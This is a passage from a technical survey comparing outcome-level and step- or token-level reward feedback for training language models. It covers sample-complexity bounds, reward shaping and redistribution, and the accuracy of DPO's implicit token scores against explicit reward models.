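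That randomness accounts for much of the difficulty. With exact sums, a learner could find the better buttons by solving linear equations from about $H$ trajectories, however small $\Delta$ was. With noisy labels, it needs roughly the variance of the noise divided by $\Delta^2$. Choosing badly at a fixed share of the steps costs an amount proportional to $H\Delta$, which plays the role of $\varepsilon$. Three versions of the label then give these approximate requirements, ignoring constants and logarithms:

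| Label on the button machine | Variance of the noise | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or $H$ for the whole trajectory | $H^2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sum of a random 0 or 1 from each step | $H$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The 0 or 1 from each step, seen separately | 1 | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

On this machine, adding up the rewards multiplies the number of trajectories needed by $H$, and the cruder label multiplies it by $H$ again. Since about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough here with step-level labels, the $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound must come from other, harder problems. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing the step rewards into one label. Strictly, it is the ratio between two worst cases, and the loss on a particular task can be larger or smaller.

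For preferences, they obtain the same leading rate, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. These constants can be very large. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly choices respond to differences in total reward, so that the Bradley–Terry probability is $\sigma(\gamma(R^1 - R^2))$. The number of comparisons in the bound then grows by a factor of $1 + 1/\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\min_{|w| \le H} \sigma(\gamma w)\big(1-\sigma(\gamma w)\big).$$

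With $\gamma = 1$, this factor is about $2e^H$, or 44,000 for 10 steps and nearly a billion for 20. Setting $\gamma = 1/H$ keeps the choices from becoming lopsided, but then $1/\alpha$ is about $10H^2$ and the bound rises to the order of $H^6/\varepsilon^2$. The phrase "same rate" is therefore accurate only if $\gamma$ and $H$ are both fixed. These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need less data. The problem may also be milder for text, where total rewards need not have a wider range for 1,000-token responses than for 100-token ones.

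### One label per segment

Feedback can also fall between the two extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each trajectory into $m$ equal segments and gives the learner one label per segment. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and lets the learner collect its own trajectories. It measures regret, which is the total reward lost over $K$ trajectories compared with always following the best policy.

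How much smaller segments help depends on the kind of label. If each label is a noisy sum of the rewards in its segment and the learner knows how actions change the state, the best achievable regret is about $d\sqrt{HK}$ for any number of segments. So in the worst case, one label for the whole trajectory is as good as one per step, up to logarithmic factors.

If the label is only a yes or no, with a probability given by the logistic function of the segment's total, regret can't fall below the order of

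$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}\; d\,\sqrt{Km},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward of a step. For $H r_{\max} = 20$, the part that depends on $m$ is about 22,000 for one segment, 210 for two and 17 for five. The reason is the same as for lopsided comparisons: a long segment can have such a high or low total that the answer is almost always the same. By this formula, splitting stops helping at 20 segments, when each segment's total is at most 1.

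Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose segment boundaries based on the content of a trajectory, and equal-length segments still give the best guarantee. This is only weak evidence against segments that follow the meaning of a text, like those of Yin and colleagues, because in the theoretical model a label is informative wherever the segment starts, while a person may be unable to judge half a phrase.

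### When outcome labels fail

All the polynomial bounds above assume that the goal is a sum of step rewards. For tasks in which every step must be right, Ren and Xie prove a $2^H$ lower bound, again using the button machine. One hidden sequence of presses scores 1, and every other sequence scores 0. Random presses match the hidden sequence with probability $2^{-H}$, so a dataset much smaller than $2^H$ almost certainly contains only zeros. With step labels, a single trajectory would reveal the hidden sequence, because a wrong press means that the other button was right.

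One measure of the loss compares differences in step rewards with differences in outcomes. Two hidden sequences that disagree at every step have different step rewards everywhere, but their outcomes differ on only two of the $2^H$ possible trajectories. For scoring rules that preserve more of the difference and allow values to be computed step by step, the loss is again polynomial.

We can rewrite this task's reward as a sum over steps by giving the whole reward at the last press, but then the state has to record whether all the earlier presses were right. The best policy always makes the last correct press after an unbroken run of correct ones, while this happens in the data with probability $2^{-H}$. $C_{\text{sa}}$ therefore rises from 2 to $2^H$, and the polynomial bounds are no longer useful.

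Outcome labels can also fail when the goal is a simple sum of two rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect their own trajectories. They first prove that outcome labels can be enough. With either scores or preferences, the number of trajectories needed is polynomial in $H$ and in the coverability of the problem. Coverability is the best value of $C_{\text{sa}}$ that any single dataset could achieve for all candidate policies at once. Their algorithm fits rewards and values jointly, because fitting the reward first can leave such a learner stuck.

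They then construct a class of problems with just two steps and known transitions, in which each reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With only the sum, the number of trajectories any algorithm needs to get within 0.1 of the best policy grows exponentially with $d$. Learning from the sum is as hard as a problem where almost every action earns the same reward and only a tiny region around a hidden direction earns more. The sum can be this uninformative even when the individual rewards are informative, because one reward can rise by exactly as much as the other falls.

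The two results are compatible because coverability in these problems must be exponentially large. A learner with step rewards still succeeds because the simple form of each reward lets it generalise to actions it has never tried. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarantees based on such structure may not hold when outcome labels replace step rewards.

### Text has no junctions

For language models, the main difficulty is that each state contains all the tokens so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The last state and action together contain the complete response, so the probability of reaching them is the probability of writing that response. $C_{\text{sa}}$ therefore equals $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO and suggest that their bounds improve on earlier ones in settings such as robotics, where different movements can lead to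 the same position.

The intuition behind the lemma also fails for text, because two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The proof relied on different trajectories reaching the same state, where the data show what happens when the beginning of one is followed by the ending of another.

Small differences between policies then multiply across tokens. If a target policy makes each token of some response 10% more likely than it is in the data, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely after 100 tokens and $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely after 500. A bound proportional to such a number gives no useful guarantee, and the bounds for step-level feedback contain the same $C_{\text{sa}}$. For text, these theorems therefore don't show whether labels on whole responses are enough or lose much.

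The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits this problem. If the reference policy wrote the data, the best penalised policy makes a response at most $e^{\rho/\beta}$ times as likely as the data do, where $\rho$ is the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards. This limit doesn't depend on length. For the two answers about atmospheric gases, with rewards of 3 and 1, it is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ but 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty can make the guarantees meaningful for text, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

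Density ratios may also exaggerate the difficulty. They treat two prefixes that differ by one comma as unrelated states, whereas a neural network will usually score them alike. Ren and Xie note that one can replace the ratios with measures that count only differences the candidate functions can detect. Liu and colleagues' bounds for known transitions contain no coverage ratio, because evidence about a feature in one state applies wherever that feature occurs. How much this reduces the difficulty depends on whether a network's features capture what makes a step good in contexts it has not seen.

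### The cost of finding a good response

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how many times a policy must generate a response and have it scored, whereas the results on fixed datasets mainly concern the number of labels. The model in the paper generates one token at a time, and only its last layer is trained. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct, and a process reward is 1 after each token if every token so far is correct.

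With outcome rewards, the learner has to sample complete responses until one is right. With process rewards, it can sample each token until one passes the check, then move on to the next. If the starting model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, finding a correct response of 20 tokens takes about a million attempts with outcome rewards, but only about 40 token checks with process rewards. For a model that initially guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, the corresponding terms in the bounds for a response of $H$ tokens are $k^H$ with outcome rewards and $Hk$ with process rewards.

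Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the number of reward queries needed with outcome rewards can hardly be reduced. In the worst case, any algorithm that can sample from the starting model needs a number of queries that grows in inverse proportion to the model's probability of a correct response on its hardest prompts. This inverse probability is the trajectory coverage of a policy that always answers correctly. With process rewards, the number of queries instead grows in proportion to the number of tokens divided by the probability of the least likely correct token. In their experiment on prompts where the starting model almost never succeeded, only training with process rewards made progress.

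They contrast their lower bound with the result of Jia and colleagues and call the barrier computational rather than statistical. Even with a reward model that scores complete responses perfectly, the policy may have to generate exponentially many of them before one scores well. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the task in the lower bound is text-like and requires every token to be right, so the polynomial bound of Jia and colleagues would not apply to it anyway. But the lower bound shows that more labels on whole responses can't remove the need to generate so many responses. Process rewards remove it here because they are always right about unfinished responses, which isn't guaranteed for a model trained only on whole-response labels.

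## Can redistributing the reward recover what is lost?

Dividing a reward among tokens can't make up for missing labels, but it can reduce the number of responses a policy has to generate while it learns. The size of that reduction depends on the value model, which PPO already uses to assign credit to individual tokens. If the value model's predictions are accurate, dividing the reward among tokens gives no further benefit.

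### No new information about preferences

Token rewards computed from a set of comparisons and a pretrained model contain no information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons and the model already contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the result in information theory that no calculation on data can increase the information they contain about their source.

Real learners don't extract everything from their data, so one calculation can get more out of the same labels than another. Any such gain comes from an assumption built into the model. For example, a reward model that scores a claim mainly by nearby words can mark down "The third is carbon dioxide" in answers that no annotator has compared. If it instead learns to mark down every mention of carbon dioxide, it will also penalise correct answers about Venus, whose atmosphere is mostly that gas.

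Methods that divide a finished reward model's score and preserve the total can't gain even in this way. Every response keeps its score, so the best policy and any mistakes in the reward model stay the same. Training a new scorer changes the scores of responses that nobody compared, for better or worse. PRIME obtains new information in each round, but this comes from new outcome labels rather than from redistributing the reward.

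### Would token rewards shorten the search?

Zhong and colleagues support their method with a proposition about how many responses a learner must try. Let $A$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary (not the advantage here). A strong language model $\pi^*$ gives each token the reward $\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)$, and these rewards add up to $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ for the response. The learner proposes responses of $H$ tokens and has to find the one with the highest total reward. The number $\xi$ measures how concentrated $\pi^*$ is on its most likely response, which has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$.

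According to the proposition, the learner needs $A^H$ responses if it sees only totals, but $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ are enough if it sees every token's reward. With totals alone, a low score for one response does not rule out any other, so the learner may have to try them all. With token rewards, it can compute the probability of each prefix from the sum of the rewards so far. Further tokens can only lower that probability, so once it falls below $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can discard every response that begins with that prefix. At most $A^\xi$ prefixes of any given length can stay above that threshold, because the probabilities of all prefixes of that length sum to 1.

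If there are 10 possible tokens and 20 positions, and the favourite has a probability of 1%, then $\xi$ is 2 and the formula gives 1,000 responses instead of $10^{20}$.

The proof's count is too low, because the limit of $A^\xi$ applies to each length separately and there are $H$ lengths. Suppose there are two possible tokens and 20 positions, the most likely response has a probability of 0.6, and the probability of first departing from it at any given position is 0.02. With $\xi = 1$, the formula gives a limit of four responses. But each attempt may reveal only one more correct token, so the learner may need about 20. Counting every length raises the limit to $HA^{\xi+1}$, which is 20,000 in the earlier example and still far below $10^{20}$.

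Even the shorter search is infeasible in the worst case for text of realistic length. If the judge gives each token of its favourite 500-token response a probability of 80%, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, $\xi$ is only about 10, but $A^{\xi+1}$ is about $10^{53}$.

A more serious limitation is that the learner observes exact token rewards, which preference training does not provide. Recovered rewards can have the right total for each response but divide it differently among the tokens. In the two-token example, one reward with correct totals gave the first *a* −5 and the second *a* 6.792, so a learner that discarded openings with low sums would discard aa, the best response. Putting the whole reward on the last token also keeps the totals correct, but then the learner cannot discard any openings. The saving in the proposition therefore requires a split in which the sum so far limits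 what the finished response can score. Log-probabilities have this property, but a developer who knew the judge's exact token probabilities could generate text directly from them.

### The guarantee for rewards fitted to comparisons

Zhong and colleagues' guarantee for the theoretical version of RTO does start from comparisons. It assumes that a token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta$. After fitting the weights, the algorithm lowers token rewards where the data are sparse. With high probability, the shortfall in penalised reward is at most

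$$2\varrho\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|\phi(s_t,a_t)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over responses from the best policy. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which differences in features the comparisons contain, and the norm is large for a token whose features they rarely test. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

The factor $\varrho$ grows with $\sqrt d$. The appendix shows that it also grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward. Raising that maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of pairs in the bound by about 2,300.

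This guarantee does not show that using token rewards reduces the number of labels needed. The fit uses only each response's summed features, so a model that scored whole responses from those sums would learn the same weights. Lowering the score once for the whole response, instead of token by token, would give a bound that is no larger, because the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. The learner can generalise from limited data because the theorem assumes that the same weights apply in every context.

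### Where faster learning comes from

Once the reward is fixed, placing it better can still help. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each independently worth $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the goal is to estimate the first token's effect. A good first token raises the average total reward by 2 compared with a bad one, but the other 99 tokens add noise with a variance of 99, or a standard deviation of about 10. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 800 responses of each kind. The token's own reward has no variance once the token is chosen, so one response of each kind is enough.

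The noise also affects single updates. A response with a total of $+10$ contains 55 good tokens and 45 bad ones, and the simplest algorithm makes all 100 more likely. Chen and colleagues point out in the S2T-RLHF paper that a terminal reward tends to give all tokens advantages of the same sign when the value model is imperfect.

Token rewards also let each update leave out earlier rewards. A token can't affect those rewards, so its update can count only the rewards from that token onward, a sum that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the reward-to-go. In the example, this reduces the noise for token $t$ to $100 - t$, or about 50 on average. A terminal reward doesn't allow this reduction, because every token's reward-to-go includes the whole reward.

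The learner still has to estimate the token rewards. In this example, it could fit all 100 token values to the totals at once. Because the totals are exact, this takes little more than 100 responses, far fewer than the 1,600 needed to study one token in isolation. But the fit assumes that token values add up and don't depend on context, so the estimates will be misleading if they do depend on context.

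A late reward also makes the value model slow to learn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one, can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. PPO usually estimates advantages with an older formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and applied to neural networks:

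$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the value model's prediction, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how strongly later tokens affect the estimate. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and an untrained value model predicts zero everywhere. A terminal reward of 2.0 then adds only 0.012 to the estimate for a token 100 positions earlier. A reward given at that token would count in full. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would also restore the full 2.0, but would bring back the noise from all the later tokens.

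### An accurate value model leaves nothing to gain

Let $V$ be the exact expected future reward under the current policy. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes the reward to $r' = r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and the value to $V' = V - \Phi$, so the one-step advantage is

$$r' + V'(s') - V'(s) = r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + V(s') - \Phi(s') - V(s) + \Phi(s) = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Every potential cancels. In the 100-token example with a terminal reward, the exact value of a prefix is the total worth of its tokens, because later tokens are worth zero on average. Each token therefore changes the value by exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise is gone without any redistribution.

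Shaping can help only while the value estimates are poor, by acting like a better starting point for them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two programs that learn Q-values. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its Q-values in state $s$. Given the same experiences, they make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state, as they do for a softmax.

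By the same algebra, training PPO's value model $\hat V$ on shaped rewards gives the same updates as training the sum $\hat V + \Phi$ on the original rewards, provided the software doesn't clip or rescale them differently. RED's token rewards are therefore equivalent to adding the reward model's prefix scores to PPO's value predictions. This helps if the prefix scores predict the final score better than the value model does on its own.

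The ideal potential is the value function. It reproduces RUDDER's optimal split, up to a constant that depends on the prompt, and leaves the value model with nothing to learn. But the value function changes with the policy, so a fixed split becomes outdated, while PPO's value model keeps adapting.

Even an ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. In an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the optimal value function as the potential, and the speed of learning still depended on the initial Q-values. With this potential, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero. If untried actions also start at zero, the learner can't tell them from optimal ones. A bad potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach a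 goal exponential in the size of the problem.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict. It also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment. That proof doesn't cover PPO, which doesn't build such a model.

Token rewards can help algorithms without a value model, such as GRPO, more than those with one, but accurate token rewards can take a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations from it. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reward beat standard GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. It finished 14.3 percentage points behind standard GRPO when both generated the same number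 of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both trained for the same time. Reading token scores from an existing model avoids this sampling, though those scores may be less accurate.

### When redistribution does harm

Changing the total reward of a response changes what the policy learns. If a scorer's token rewards are 0.1 too high on average, 25 tokens of padding add 2.5 to the total, which lifts a bad answer with a reward of 1 above a good one with a reward of 3. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. *RREDCoT* (2026), which divides rewards among segments of a model's reasoning, criticises several variants of GRPO for rescaling token rewards without preserving the total. RTO and PRIME change the totals deliberately, which helps only if the added scores reflect quality.

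Discounting can change the objective even if redistribution keeps the undiscounted sum of rewards the same. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 2.0 at the end of a 200-token response is discounted to about 0.27 at its start. If the method assigns a worse response its full reward of 1.5 at the first token, training will favor that response. Shaping avoids this if it uses the same discount, but a method that only splits a score into parts does not correct for discounting.

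A subtler problem is that a token's reward can depend on later tokens, as it does with attention weights and Shapley values. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a token's update may ignore earlier rewards only if they are already fixed given the prefix. If the current token can still change them, ignoring them biases the gradient.

The bias can train the policy to prefer the lower-scoring answer. Suppose a policy has written "nitrogen oxygen and", and the reward model gives the answer 2.0 if it ends in "argon" and 1.0 if it ends in "helium". The attention method gives the last token 10% of the score if it is "argon", but 80% if it is the unexpected "helium". The token "helium" therefore receives a reward of 0.8, while "argon" receives only 0.2.

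| Last token | Total | Paid to earlier tokens | Paid to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| argon | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| helium | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The totals are unchanged, and the total for "argon" is still higher. But an algorithm that counts only the rewards from the last token onward compares 0.2 with 0.8 and makes "helium" more likely. Counting the earlier rewards too would correct the error, but every token would then receive the full score, as with a terminal reward.

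Ignoring later rewards also causes bias, unless their expected sum doesn't depend on the current token. If the reward comes only at the end, an algorithm that uses only immediate rewards learns nothing about the first token.

### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

Many methods estimate how promising each step is and use the estimate as that step's reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, however bad, is a valid reward. For text, $A^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$, so using the advantage as the reward is shaping with $\mu$'s value function as the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

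The Q-function of $\mu$ has no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a policy chooses an opening, b or c, and then one of two endings. The endings earn 1 or 0 after b, and 2/3 or 1/2 after c. The policy $\mu$ starts with b and always picks the worse ending, so its Q-value is 0 for b and 1/2 for c. The table shows the result of each opening if the policy in training then picks the better ending.

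| Opening | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses c and loses 1/3 of a point. The Q-value of c already includes the reward that $\mu$ would earn from the ending, and the learner then receives the ending's reward as well. Advantages avoid this double counting, for the same reason as in the stepping-stone example.

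The counterexample applies to methods that use Q-values as rewards and add them up. Q-RM doesn't add up its Q-values, so it avoids this particular mistake.

A valid reward may still be of little use in training. If $\mu$ almost never succeeds, its value stays near zero until the end, and its advantages are little better than a terminal reward. Estimation errors also add up. If the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss by $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, plus any shortfall in optimising the policy, where $C \ge 1$ measures coverage. With $H = 500$ steps, an error of 0.001 per step makes this bound at least 1, the largest possible loss on their scale.

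### Fitting the reward before exploring

A learner that collects new labels as it trains can also go wrong by fitting its step rewards separately from its value function. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in their paper on outcome-based online learning. The first choice makes no difference, and the second is between actions 1 and 2. The learner sees only the total reward over both steps and considers two possible reward functions.

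| Candidate reward | First step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has tried only action 2, both candidates fit its data perfectly. If it settles on the false one, action 2 looks better, so it picks action 2 again, and the new label also fits both candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that this can continue forever, even with an algorithm designed to act on optimistic value estimates. The loss is only 0.01, but it remains however much more data the learner collects this way.

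The paper's own algorithm chooses the reward and the value function together, favouring combinations with a high predicted total. That total is 0.40 under the true reward and 0.39 under the false one, so the learner tries action 1, and the result reveals the error.

A language model samples its responses, so it would probably try action 1 occasionally, and a single total of 0.40 would rule out the false reward. Sampling helps little with responses that the policy almost never writes. The classical pipeline is more vulnerable to this error because it collects no new human labels after fitting the reward model. Even if the policy tries the better response, no new label corrects that response's score.

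## How accurately do recovered scores judge tokens and steps?

To test token scores without training a policy on them, researchers can check whether low scores fall on actual mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues offered the first evidence of this kind for DPO. They took a Reddit post about a job interview and a correct summary of it, which said that the writer had been offered 38k for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then used a DPO-trained summariser like those in their beam-search test to colour each token by its log-ratio. The false tokens in both errors stood out, even though the second error came after the first, and the scores of the other tokens barely changed.

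They call for larger studies. A few selected examples can't show how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct word. The test also doesn't separate false words from unlikely ones. Suppose the reference policy gives "38" a probability of 90% at that point and ten other numbers, including "250", 1% each, and training only squares and rescales these probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, "38" would then score +0.10 and "250" would score −4.4, although the model had learned nothing about salaries. A better test would also insert words that are true but unexpected.

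In a less encouraging example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform scores across two responses. It gave several wrong tokens lower scores, including a false "13", but missed subtler differences. The set of tokens with the largest log-ratios also changes during training, much as the learned weights in *Se-DPO* do.

### Tests on many responses

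Li and colleagues asked 20 people ten questions each about whether RED's token rewards highlighted the most important tokens in a response. The raters judged 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. They did not label the tokens themselves, because responses can exceed 1,000 tokens, so a sequence they judged reasonable could still contain many errors.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used a more objective test. It swapped a concept that conflicted with a user's profile for one that matched, and the log-ratios changed most at the swapped words. But the model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the user's profile in its prompt, so the result doesn't show what DPO learns from comparisons.

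*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a fuller test could look like. Two strong models, GPT-5 and o3, labeled which tokens were wrong in solutions to mathematics problems, and human raters scored the quality of these labels at 4.63 out of 5. A detector with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on token labels from other models, reached an F1 score of 63.6 on one benchmark. (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged.) There still seems to be no comparable test of DPO's log-ratios against human labels for tokens or short spans.

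The evidence is better for unfinished responses. Nikulkov cut both responses in each preference pair in half and checked whether a scorer still gave the half from the preferred response a higher score. Ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters did so only 48–60% of the time, which is close to guessing. This is a serious problem for RED, which builds its token rewards from such prefix scores. Scorers trained with DPO reached 74–80%, so their partial sums contain information about quality, but they improved little with size. At 32 billion parameters, the DPO scorer was right on 78.3% of half responses and 82.6% of complete ones, while Nikulkov's TCRM reached 88.9% and 93.6%.

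### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

A DPO model can also score complete responses, using the log-ratio as the reward. Researchers call a model used this way an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model instead computes its score with a separate output layer.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. They report that the implicit model lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that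 wrote the responses.

On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B was also less accurate than explicit reward models. It chose the right response in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 62–70% for three explicit models of similar size. Those models had different training data, so the implicit form may account for only part of the gap.

### Reliance on surface wording

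Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the words themselves. Their analysis follows one training step on a pair with winner $y^w$ and loser $y^l$, and asks how the score of a new response $\bar y$ changes. Let $h$ be the hidden representation of a text, the list of numbers that the network computes after reading it. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that training changes only the output layer. For an explicit model, the change is then proportional to

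$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^w} - h_{y^l} \rangle.$$

The score rises if the new response's representation aligns more closely with the winner's than with the loser's. Since representations tend to capture meaning, what is learned can carry over to a paraphrase that uses none of the same words.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair of positions, $k$ and $l$, has a coefficient

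$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid s_l) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar s_k) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar s_k)\,\pi(v \mid s_l),$$

where $s_l$ and $\bar s_k$ are the texts before the two tokens. If the tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when either token would have fitted in the other's place. Synonyms are a typical case.

Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 30%, and "No" and "Nope" 10% each. Training on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No" raises the score of "Yes" by 0.6 and lowers the score of "No" by 1.4, in arbitrary units. The scores of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by 0.4, because some of the extra probability for "Yes" comes from them. The equal changes give no information about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope", and the score of "Sure" falls even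 though it is a good answer.

Razin and colleagues prove that, when training responses are one token long and the hidden representations stay fixed, an implicit reward model remains at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

The failure was even larger in a small experiment. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

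They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
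| | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, however, the implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code, which the theory does not explain. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found a tie, but Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on chat.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can judge answers well without generating them well. This counts against a rival explanation, close to the argument for Q-RM, that an implicit model has to generate answers as well as judge them, and in many tasks finding a correct answer is harder than checking one. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $\delta = \beta$, the chance of generating a correct answer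 need only rise from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet it never generated a valid route. Removing the reference policy from the implicit model didn't close the accuracy gap between implicit and explicit models, and training explicit models on the representations of all tokens didn't create such a gap.

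Reliance on particular words should make token scores less accurate than totals. Suppose the true reward for each token in the better response is 0.3 higher than for its counterpart in the other, and the difference between their recovered scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 tokens, the true difference is 30 and the typical error is 10, so the totals rank the responses correctly 99.9% of the time. A comparison of two single tokens is right only 62% of the time. In addition, the preference labels constrain only the totals. The claim that token scores are less accurate is an inference from the theory, since Razin and colleagues tested only complete responses and left scores for intermediate steps to future work.

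### Step labels for choosing among solutions

Lightman and colleagues published the best-known comparison of step labels and outcome labels in 2023. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4 to predict human labels for each step, and another to predict whether the final answer was correct. They then used each model to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem. The step-trained model's picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, while the outcome-trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the sampled answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%.

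The training sets differed, however. The outcome-trained model was trained on over ten times as many solutions, while the step labels came mostly from convincing wrong ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models, all trained on the same solutions and labeled by the large step-trained model. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than labels based on checking final answers, because the large model could detect wrong reasoning that reached the right answer.

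This smaller experiment is the cleaner evidence that outcome labels leave out useful information, but it doesn't test log-ratios. Choosing a good solution also doesn't require finding the error in a bad one. In *PRMBench* (2025), seven process reward models scored from 47.0 to 65.5 at judging steps, on the benchmark's own scale. When they chose among eight solutions, they scored within 2.4 points of each other, and their ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking at judging steps.

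### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or report that there is none. Human experts labeled the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores zero. A process reward model also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong, and the benchmark sets this threshold using the easiest of its four subsets.

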